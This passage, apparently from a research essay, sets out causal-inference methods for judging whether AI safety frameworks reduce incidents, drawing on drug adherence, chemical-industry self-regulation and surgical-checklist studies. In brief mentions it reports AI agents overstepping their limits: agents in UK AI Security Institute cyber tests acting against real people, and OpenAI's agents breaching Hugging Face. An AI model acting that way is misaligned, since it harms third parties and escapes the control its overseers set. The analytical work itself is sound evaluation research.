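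The two examples Fixsen gives fall short of this standard. In a study of therapy for insomnia, the correlation between therapists' fidelity and patients' results was 0.30. In a study of 25 therapists who treated the families of young offenders, the correlation between fidelity and reoffending was −0.61 (negative because higher fidelity went with less reoffending). The second result is still strong, since 8% of the young people whose families saw the therapists with the highest fidelity reoffended, compared with 34% for the therapists with the lowest.

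A correlation also depends on how much the sites differ in fidelity. If every hospital gives an essential treatment to about 95% of patients, fidelity varies too little to show much relation to survival. A high correlation can also mislead, since good management may explain both the fidelity and the results. The 0.70 standard is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate a measure than as a test it must pass.

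Researchers can't calculate a correlation between adoption fidelity and catastrophes while every developer's catastrophe count is zero. They could use resistance to jailbreaks instead, but with only twelve developers, an observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

Fixsen's argument suggests confirming that a company has carried out an AI framework before judging the framework's outcomes. Judging them earlier risks a Type III error. He describes a health programme in Bangladesh whose staff initially delivered only 30–60% of what its designers intended. Researchers gave them extra support until fidelity reached 86–93%, and only then began the experiment.

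### Years without a catastrophe

A developer might argue that its framework works because nothing terrible has happened. Suppose twelve developers have each had a framework for two years without a catastrophe, making 24 developer-years. If each developer has the same chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ developer-years is

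$$(1-p)^n$$

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Two years without a catastrophe at twelve developers make 24 developer-years. The rule of three divides 3 by that number to give a 95% upper limit of 12.5% on each developer's yearly risk, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%. A risk that high would mean a 78% chance of at least one catastrophe a year across all twelve. The true risk may be far lower, but the two-year record alone can't establish that. To show that the risk is below 1% a year, researchers would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 25 years from the same twelve companies.

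Showing that frameworks reduced the risk is harder still. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% per developer, the chance of no catastrophe in 24 developer-years is 62%. If frameworks halve the risk to 1%, the chance is 79%. If these two possibilities seemed equally likely at first, 24 developer-years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that frameworks halved the risk from 50% to only 56%. Models are also becoming more capable, so a lack of catastrophes with older models is a poor guide to the risk from newer ones.

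Near-misses, events that could have caused severe harm but didn't, are more common than catastrophes and so provide more data. Using them to estimate the risk of catastrophe assumes that the two have similar causes and that the proportion of near-misses that become catastrophes stays about the same. If a company's near-misses fall from 20 a year to 10, but its newer models are so capable that each near-miss is twice as likely to end in catastrophe, the overall risk hasn't changed. The fall could also be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

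Leading indicators, such as the cost of a jailbreak or the time staff take to stop a misbehaving agent, can be measured even when there are no near-misses. Using them requires a similar assumption, that improving the indicator reduces the harm. For the cost of a jailbreak, this is plausible if the attacker has little money and needs a model's help, but much less so if the attacker is a government that can spend millions of dollars or train its own model.

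A detailed account of a single near-miss can also help, because it may show which step failed. After its agents acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. A researcher studying a developer's framework could check whether the framework required each of those controls before a similar incident, and whether the developer had them in place.

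## Separating the framework's effect from the kind of company that adopts it

Suppose a researcher with a good outcome measure finds that developers with safety frameworks have fewer incidents than developers without them. The frameworks may have caused the difference, or the developers that chose to adopt them may have been more careful all along. Such self-selection has produced a large difference in death rates between two groups of patients who were both taking placebos.

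### The gap that would exist anyway

Let $D$ be 1 for a developer that adopts a framework and 0 for one that doesn't. Each developer has two possible numbers of incidents, $Y(1)$ with a framework and $Y(0)$ without one. Writing $E$ for an average, the difference that a researcher observes between the groups has two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y \mid D=1]-E[Y \mid D=0]}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on adopters}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{gap that would exist anyway}}$$

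A researcher can measure the difference in incidents between adopters and non-adopters, but not how much of it is due to the frameworks and how much to the kind of company that adopts them. Separating the two requires knowing how many incidents the adopters would have had without their frameworks, which no one can observe.

Suppose that without a framework, adopters would have had 2 incidents per 100 releases and non-adopters 6, and that the framework cuts adopters' incidents by 10%.

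| | No frameworks anywhere | Adopters have frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Non-adopters | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The adopters now have 4.2 fewer incidents per 100 releases than the non-adopters, a 70% difference. The framework accounts for 0.2 of that, or about 5% of the gap, and the other 4.0 existed before adoption. More data of the same kind, even from a thousand developers, would let the researcher measure the 4.2 very precisely but not divide it between the framework's effect and the earlier difference.

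### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of drugs for heart attack survivors, enrolled 8,341 men between 1966 and 1969. One of the drugs, clofibrate, alters the fats in the blood, and it made almost no difference to how many men died. In 1980 the investigators divided the men by how faithfully they had taken their capsules. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the death rates over five years.

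| Group | Took at least 80% of capsules | Took fewer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

In the clofibrate row, the death rate was 39% lower among men who took the drug properly than among those who didn't. This isn't evidence that the drug worked, because the gap was even larger among men on the placebo, which could not have kept anyone alive. The men who took their pills properly must have differed from the others in some way that affected their survival.

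The investigators tried to adjust for these differences using 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but this only reduced the placebo gap from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many researchers concluded that no adjustment for faithfulness could be trusted.

That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reanalysed the placebo group and corrected two weaknesses in the 1980 method. First, the original investigators had assumed that a man who missed a clinic visit took no capsules. Men who had just missed a visit died at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so this assumption counted dying men as non-adherent. Second, the investigators could not adjust for what happened after the trial began. If a man developed heart failure, stopped taking his capsules and died, his records from the first day would not show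 the heart failure.

Murray and Hernán assumed instead that a man who missed a visit carried on as before, for up to three visits in a row. They also gave extra weight to men whose behaviour was unusual for someone with their medical history, which makes the men who followed the treatment and those who didn't more alike. The gap was 11.0 points before adjustment, 7.0 after adjusting for the men's condition at the start, and 2.5 after adjusting for later changes in their health. The last figure is statistically compatible with no gap. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) tried better models and got estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points, with wide margins of error.

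So adjustment can work, but it required data on 39 characteristics of nearly 2,800 men, with most of them measured again every four months for five years. Nobody has records like these for AI companies. Even with them, a dozen developers would be far too few, because there would be more characteristics to adjust for than companies.

The same pattern appears in other trials. In a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, 5.1% of patients who took their placebo faithfully died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. In a pooled analysis of several trials, good adherence was associated with 45% lower odds of death for real drugs and 44% lower for placebos.

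Comparing faithful adopters of safety frameworks with unfaithful ones isn't enough to isolate a framework's effect, even though all these companies, unlike non-adopters, chose to adopt. A company that carries out its whole framework may have more safety staff, better engineers and more patient managers, and these would reduce incidents even if the framework did nothing. The placebo patients show the same problem, although they had all volunteered for the trial and taken at least 80% of their capsules during a preliminary period before it started.

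Events after adoption matter for companies too. A company that rushes a release to match a competitor might skip its promised tests and also overlook a security flaw that leads to an incident. The rush would then cause both the low fidelity and the incident. Missing evidence can create the same problem as the missed visits. If a scorer counts it as a broken promise, a company that stops publishing during a crisis will get a low fidelity score when incidents are most likely.

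### Who scored well on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied sixteen companies, all of which had signed the White House commitments, so they couldn't compare adopters with non-adopters. But they found large differences between groups of signatories.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
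| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

These two comparisons are nearly the same because the July group consists of the six Forum members and one other company, Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so there is little sign that signing early was associated with a high score outside the Forum.

To see how likely the six Forum members would be to take the top six places by chance, imagine assigning the memberships to the sixteen companies at random. The number of ways to do this is

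$$\binom{16}{6}=8{,}008$$

and only one of them gives the memberships to the six highest scorers. The probability is therefore 1 in 8,008. Even if somebody had tried 20 ways of grouping the companies and reported only the most striking one, the chance of a result this extreme would be at most about 1 in 400.

This makes luck a very poor explanation, but the calculation can't identify the cause. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised scores. Or the companies with the most staff and public attention may have joined the Forum and would have scored well anyway. The dates of joining don't show which explanation is right. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, only seven months before the study's cut-off, and both scored 66.7%. That is lower than the score of any of the four founding members, as one would expect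 if membership helps gradually, but well above that of the best non-member, IBM, at 53.3%.

A small part of the 34-point gap comes from the scoring rules. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they were members of this one. If all six members earned that point, leaving the indicator out would narrow the gap by about two points.

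Wang and colleagues suspect self-selection among the early signatories. They doubt that extra time explains the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off. They suggest instead that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed because of it. A company's own account of what it would otherwise have done is weak evidence, but a dated list of the practices it had before signing would be useful.

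### When the most dangerous developers adopt first

Self-selection can also make a good framework look bad. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even if the treatment works. Similarly, the developers with the most capable models may adopt frameworks first because their models are the most dangerous, or because governments and the public put the most pressure on them.

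Suppose that without frameworks, adopters would have had 10 incidents per 100 releases and non-adopters 4, because adopters make the most capable models and criminals prefer those. If frameworks halve the adopters' rate to 5, it is still 25% higher than the non-adopters' rate, so a critic could conclude that frameworks make things worse. The observed gap of +1 is the sum of the frameworks' effect (−5) and the gap that would have existed without them (+6).

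Careful management may lower adopters' incident counts while dangerous models raise them, and there's no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. A researcher who finds no difference between adopters and other companies therefore hasn't shown that frameworks are useless. One who finds a small benefit can't call it a minimum without knowing which bias is larger.

The problem also arises within a single company. A developer usually applies its strictest safeguards to its most capable model, so a comparison with its smaller models may suggest that strict safeguards are associated with more misuse.

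The natural remedy is to compare developers whose models are about equally capable. This works only if some developers at each level of capability have no framework. If every developer of the most capable models has one, any estimate of a framework's effect at that level has to be extrapolated from weaker models, which may attract different attackers and be able to do less harm.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

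Researchers have studied these problems for decades in voluntary environmental programmes, one of which, Responsible Care, closely resembles AI safety frameworks. The main American chemical trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. At first the programme had no compulsory outside check, and in its first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

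In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known were more likely to be members. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names they recognised.) Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had the most to learn from other members and the most to gain from the programme's reputation.

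In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between companies, and found no significant effect of membership. This result depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Membership grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. A before-and-after comparison of members alone would have missed this and shown a great improvement. One possible reason, King and Lenox suggest, is that the programme directed public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme also affected the comparison group, and comparing the two groups would understate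 what it achieved. Safety frameworks could similarly affect developers that haven't adopted one, for example if customers begin to ask them for similar tests.

### What later studies found

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* raises two main objections to this work: the direction of the self-selection bias was unknown, and King and Lenox relied on unreliable production figures. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

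They looked for something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct influence on the plant they were studying. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme, although nothing about Louisiana has changed. Economists call this kind of influence an instrument. It can remove even differences that nobody has measured, but only if it affects the outcome solely by making the company more likely to join. The method would fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

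Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that companies that had more difficulty cutting pollution tended to join, so a simple comparison made the programme look worse than it was. Even after they corrected for this, the programme did not reduce pollution per worker on average. In some versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker by 7–9%. In the published version of the study, the estimated rise in pollution intensity was about 15%.

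The same two researchers reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used official pressure over pollution as an instrument and estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching plants in the programme with similar plants outside it gave an estimate of only 0.66, but matching can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. If the instrument is sound, the larger figure suggests that accident-prone companies tended to join. But official pressure over pollution might also make a company more careful about accidents, so the true effect could be closer to the smaller figure.

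A programme may therefore help with one kind of harm and not another, so researchers studying safety frameworks should expect to estimate the effect on each separately. Companies can also benefit from a programme that achieves little. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the chemical industry set up its programme, an accident at one company did less damage to the others. That gives companies a reason to join even if they don't intend to change.

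### Whether outside audits help

Many people blame poor results on the lack of outside checks. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides used data on more than 30,000 companies and found that non-participants in voluntary programmes performed 7.7% better than participants overall, and 24% better than participants in programmes that let companies monitor themselves. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, which combines 103 studies of 23 programmes, similarly finds that participants do better in programmes with more rigorous rules. These comparisons have the same self-selection problem, because strict programmes may attract companies that were already prepared to comply.

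Responsible Care offers a more direct test, since it made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and finds no discernible average effect of the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but certification clearly didn't cause a large drop in emissions or accidents.

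The auditor's incentives may matter more than whether an audit takes place. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law already required outside audits. Plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than it would cost to take the measurements. Under this system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many were just below it.

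For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

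Because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, self-selection can't explain these results. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, though, and the plants faced a regulator that could close them. Six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but this arrangement will start out closer to Gujarat's old system, since the companies choose the auditors. The nuclear power industry is a more encouraging precedent for self-regulation. King and Lenox cite research crediting its self-regulatory body with reducing the risk of accidents, but that body was backed by a government regulator, which once ordered a shutdown after receiving the body's assessment.

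### Checks for hidden differences

Some checks can expose a difference between two groups of companies, and each can weaken a particular alternative explanation. No check can prove that the groups would have had the same results without frameworks.

**Trends before adoption.** Suppose adopters had 8, 6 and then 4 incidents per 100 releases in the three years before they adopted a framework, and 2 in the year after, while non-adopters had 8 throughout. Adopters end up with 75% fewer incidents than non-adopters, but they would have done so without the framework if their earlier trend had continued. If the two groups had instead moved in parallel before adoption, the researcher could largely rule out that the adopters were continuing an earlier improvement. Parallel trends can't rule out the effect of another change made at the same time, such as a new head of security who introduced the framework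 along with many other measures. Difference-in-differences studies, which rely on parallel trends, have the same weakness. For AI, there are also few comparable measurements from before the first framework in 2023.

**Outcomes the framework could not affect.** *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites research in which people who took a placebo faithfully also had better outcomes for motor vehicle and workplace accidents. Heart pills don't prevent such accidents, which suggests that the faithful takers differed from the others in some general way. A researcher could check whether developers with high fidelity also have fewer ordinary service outages, which a framework for severe risks should hardly influence. If they do, good management probably explains some of their better safety record too. If not, general competence is a less likely explanation, but the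 developers could still differ in a way that affects only misuse. The same paper cites studies in which faithful placebo takers did better in other ways, but which found no link between adherence and broken wrists.

Researchers can also run this check with commitments instead of outcomes. Some commitments, such as publishing a change log on time, can't plausibly prevent a cyberattack. If keeping them predicts fewer incidents as strongly as keeping commitments about safeguards does, that suggests the link reflects the kind of company that keeps its commitments, much as patients who reliably take a placebo can fare better than those who don't.

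If frameworks work, companies that apply them more fully should see larger improvements. A researcher who doesn't find this pattern has some reason to doubt the effect, provided that the companies differ enough in fidelity. Finding the pattern is much weaker evidence that frameworks work, because in drug trials even patients who took a placebo faithfully lived longer than those who didn't. Results for harmful drugs are more informative. In the pooled analysis, patients who took them faithfully had 2.9 times the odds of dying compared with those who didn't, so the drugs' own effect outweighed any advantage faithful patients usually have.

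Evidence that a framework works is more convincing if the improvement appears only where the company added safeguards. Suppose a company adds a promised safeguard for biology but not for cybersecurity, and successful misuse falls only in biology. General good management can't easily explain this, because the same managers run both areas. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for a similar pattern, and estimated that the programme cut the accidents most relevant to its codes by 86%, and all accidents by 69%. But the 86% is a reduction of 5.75 accidents per 100 plants, which is larger than the reduction of 2.99 for all accidents. Unless other accidents rose, at least one of these estimates must be far off.

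**Bounds on hidden confounding.** A researcher can also calculate how strong a hidden difference would need to be to explain the whole result. Suppose non-adopters have $R$ times as many incidents as adopters. Some hidden trait, such as a weak security team, multiplies a company's incidents by $a$ and is $b$ times as common among non-adopters. The largest ratio that the trait could produce by itself is

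$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, each must be at least $R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$ to explain the whole gap. In the invented case at the start, non-adopters had 3.3 times as many incidents as adopters, so $a$ and $b$ would each have to be at least about 6.1. Weaker traits could explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

A high bound can be falsely reassuring. The unfaithful placebo patients died 1.87 times as often as the faithful ones, which gives a bound of about 3.1. Hidden differences produced that gap, with a smaller contribution from the missed visits, even though a hidden trait that triples the risk of death and is three times as common in one group may sound far-fetched.

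The bound is even weaker when there are only a few companies, because a trait can easily be present in every non-adopter and no adopter. In that case $b$ is infinite, and $a$ only has to equal $R$. Of the nine leading developers in the AI Safety Index, the five with published frameworks are all American, and the other four are Chinese or French. If those four had 3.3 times as many incidents as the American five, any effect of being based outside the United States that multiplied incidents by 3.3 could explain the entire difference.

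## Study designs for estimating the effect

If every adopter has a hidden trait that every non-adopter lacks, no adjustment can remove the trait's effect from a comparison of the two groups. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing a developer with itself at an earlier date, with developers that haven't adopted yet, or with developers that a lottery has assigned to adopt at a different time. Studies of surgical checklists show how much the choice of comparison matters. They have used most of these designs to test roughly the same list of checks, and their results range from deaths falling by nearly half to no clear effect.

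### Before and after

The simplest design subtracts the rate of harm before adoption from the rate afterwards, assuming nothing else would have changed it. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues used it to test the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

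*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison across a province. Ontario's health ministry planned to start publishing each hospital's use of the checklist in July 2010, and the 101 hospitals in the study all introduced one between June 2008 and September 2010. The researchers compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after it, covering more than 200,000 operations in all. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as the pilot's.

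Staff in the pilot may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and Ontario's disputed compliance figures may include boxes that staff ticked without doing the checks. Selective publication could also explain part of the gap. After introducing the checklist, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. If each hospital had written up its own results and journals had preferred positive findings, most of the published results would have come from the six.

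Choosing the outcome afterwards similarly distorts the estimate. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that could be chance, and the overall rate barely changed (3.13% to 2.96%).

When an AI company announces that misuse has fallen since it adopted its safety framework, it is reporting a before-and-after study of a single company that chose to adopt the framework, chose the outcome to measure, and decided whether to publish the result. The study also compares different products, because the company will have replaced its models in the meantime.

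### Interrupted time series

If harm was already falling, a before-and-after comparison credits the framework with a fall that would have happened anyway. An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements to estimate the old trend first:

$$Y_t = a + bt + cA_t + d\,(t-T)A_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome in month $t$, $T$ is the month of adoption, and $A_t$ is 0 before adoption and 1 from month $T$ onward. The trend before adoption is $b$, any jump at adoption is $c$, and any change in the trend is $d$. The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without adoption.

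Matching Michigan, a programme in English intensive care units from 2009 to 2011, shows why the trend matters. It aimed to repeat an American success in preventing bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, infections in adult units fell by 60%, but the health system was making other changes too, and units varied a lot in how they detected and reported infections. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study based on watching staff at work, found the recommended practices in wide use in every unit the researchers observed, including two outside the programme. In the 11 units they classed as low-impact, staff responded to the programme mainly or only by collecting data. Much of the 60% fall may therefore reflect an improvement that was already under way when the programme began.

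*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that, in a Scottish study of hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014, the surgical death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 while hospitals introduced it, and 0.019 afterwards. Non-surgical patients showed no such improvement, so a general advance in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, and the study design can't separate its effect from those of the other parts.

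This design most often fails because something else changes at the same time as the framework, and that will be common in AI. For example, a developer may publish a new version of its framework in the same week as a new model. Because there is so little data from before 2023, the design is also better suited to studying later revisions of a framework than its first adoption.

### Difference-in-differences

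A difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in a comparison group's outcomes from the change in adopters' outcomes. This removes the influence of constant differences between the groups and of any shock that affects both equally, but it relies on the assumption that both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without adoption.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) examined a voluntary programme for South Carolina hospitals to introduce a surgical safety checklist. The programme's twelve steps included adapting the checklist to the hospital, testing it on a small scale and coaching the teams that used it. The study compared deaths within 30 days of surgery, adjusted for patients' risk.

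| Hospitals | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | −0.54 points |
| 44 others | 3.50% | 3.71% | +0.21 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.75 points |

If the death rate at the 14 hospitals had followed the trend at the others, it would have been 3.59% in 2013. The actual rate was 0.75 percentage points, or about 21%, lower, close to the 22% the study reports from its fuller model. More than a quarter of that gap comes from a statistically insignificant rise in the death rate at the other hospitals.

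Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, so lasting differences between them are not a good explanation. Self-selection is still a problem, though, because the study grouped hospitals by whether they completed the programme. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* says the organisers invited every hospital in the state, and Relias Media's *South Carolina ORs adopt surgery checklist* reports that all 61 acute care hospitals pledged to use the checklist. The 14 that finished resemble the heart patients who took their placebo faithfully. A hospital that lost its best managers in 2012 might have dropped out and had more deaths for that same reason. Some of the 44 probably used the checklist without finishing the programme, which would have the opposite effect on the estimate and make the programme's effect look smaller.

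One way to avoid the problem is to keep every invited hospital in the analysis. The 14 completers did nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. Weighting them at 40% and the other hospitals at 60% gives a statewide death rate of about 3.45% in 2010 and 3.36% in 2013. That fall of only 0.09 points is a much less striking result than 22%, but it has all the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison, and deaths might have risen without the programme.

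A study of AI companies should likewise group them by a decision made at the start, such as signing the Seoul commitments, and keep each company in its group even if it later abandons its framework. Comparing only the companies that followed through on their frameworks would repeat the South Carolina problem.

### Synthetic control

When only one developer adopts a framework, no single rival may be a good match for it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several non-adopters, with weights $w_j$ that the researcher chooses so that the average tracks the adopter before adoption. The estimated effect at time $t$ is

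$$Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

where developer 1 is the adopter and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the adopter had 10, 8 and 7 incidents in the three years before adoption. Developer B had 12, 10 and 8, and developer C had 8, 6 and 6. Half of B plus half of C gives 10, 8 and 7, a perfect match. In the following year B has 7 incidents and C has 5, so the synthetic developer has 6. If the adopter has 4, the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.

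The researcher has to assume that if a weighted average of other developers matched the adopter before adoption, it would have kept matching had the adopter not adopted the framework. With three years of data and freedom to choose the weights, a good match can easily be luck. A worse problem for AI is that a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the values it averages. If the adopter builds the most capable models, and capability attracts attackers, no weighted average of weaker rivals will match it.

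### Staggered introduction

Developers have published their frameworks at different times since September 2023, so those that hadn't yet adopted one can serve as the comparison for those that had. A single outside event can't easily explain improvements that follow several different adoption dates.

Urbach and colleagues tested for self-selection by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that adopted it late. They reasoned that early adopters were probably keener on the checklist, and found that the two groups had much the same results. However, 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month, which weakened the test.

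The typical mistake is to use earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones. Suppose a framework prevents two incidents in its first year, four in its second, and so on. Developer A adopts it in 2024 and developer B in 2025. In 2025, B's incidents fall by two because of its new framework, and A's fall by another two because its framework is in its second year. Comparing these changes gives an estimated effect of zero, although the framework works at both developers. Comparing adopters only with developers that haven't adopted yet avoids this error. All the leading American developers have now adopted frameworks, so this design now works best for individual commitments that some companies have added and others have not.

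### Drawing lots for the order

Developers choose when to adopt in all these designs, but a lottery can remove that choice. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a trial in two Norwegian hospitals where five surgical specialties all received the checklist, one every three to four weeks, in an order the researchers drew by lot. Each specialty was therefore part of the comparison group until it received the checklist. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits an intervention that would seem wrong to withhold.

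Complications followed 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those in which staff used all three parts of it, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. But staff skipped some or all of the checklist in 820 of the 3,083 operations after it was introduced. Excluding those operations reintroduces self-selection, since teams may skip checks when a case is rushed or difficult. Including every operation gives a drop of 7.5 points, which is the better estimate. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been due to chance.

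Even this trial has weaknesses. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% after it, because of the order in which the specialties switched. Adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the result. The small number of specialties is harder to correct for. Haugen and colleagues counted thousands of operations as separate cases without calculating how similar operations within a specialty were, so the result is probably less certain than they reported.

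No one is likely to randomise which AI companies have a safety framework. But a company that can't install a new safeguard everywhere at once could randomise the order in which its teams or products receive it. A regulator could also choose at random which company to audit next, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure how access to AI changes what people can do, but several of its warnings also apply here. People in the comparison group may use a model they aren't supposed to, members of one team may influence each other, and a developer may update the model during the study. The suggested remedies include randomising whole teams and keeping the model version fixed throughout.

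### Laws and thresholds as natural experiments

A new rule can create a natural experiment. The obvious candidate is the start of California's law on 1 January 2026, but three problems make its effect hard to isolate. Companies knew about the law from September 2025, so they could prepare. Anthropic rewrote its policy within two months of the start date for its own reasons. Companies also write their own rules, so one might make its rules easier to follow and also comply with them more carefully, and a study of the start date would measure only the combined effect. New York's law begins a year later but covers largely the same companies, so studying it would add little.

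Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the law's cut-off of $500 million in annual revenue. These companies should be similar, except that the full duties apply only to those above the cut-off. Economists call this design a regression discontinuity, and it works well when hundreds of cases lie close to the cut-off. Here there may be one or two in a given year, and a company that has just passed $500 million is probably changing quickly in other ways. According to Ziosi and co-authors, California still has to decide which companies to cover. If the state lowers the cut-off, researchers could compare the newly covered companies with those still exempt.

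Researchers could compare models just above a capability threshold with models just below it. The two groups are almost equally dangerous, but those above the threshold get stronger safeguards. The comparison fails if someone can influence which side a model falls on, and developers judge for themselves whether their models have crossed. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find models safe suggests that the models just below a threshold are not a random selection. This design would be much more credible if an outside body scored every model on the same fixed test.

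### Rivals and shared shocks

All of these comparisons assume that one company's framework doesn't affect other companies. AI companies watch each other closely, and their users can switch in minutes. Suppose an adopter and a rival each have 10 incidents a year, and a framework cuts the adopter's count to 7.

| What the rival does | Adopter | Rival | Difference-in-differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
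| Nothing changes | 7 | 10 | −3 | 17 |
| Copies half of the improvement | 7 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 15.5 |
| Receives the attackers the adopter turned away | 7 | 13 | −6 | 20 |

The estimate is most favorable in the last row, where the framework prevented nothing, and least favorable in the middle row, where it did the most good. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the total across all developers as well as the difference between them.

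Rivals also respond to each other's decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, while Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. A rival that has to explain publicly why it isn't pausing is no longer an unaffected comparison group.

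A difference-in-differences study can remove the effect of a shared shock, such as a new jailbreak method that raises misuse, only if the shock affects adopters and non-adopters equally. The breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public in July 2026, alarmed the whole industry but affected OpenAI most directly. Any study that treats OpenAI as an adopter and spans that month will mix the effect of OpenAI's framework with the reaction to the breach.

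### Twelve developers are very few

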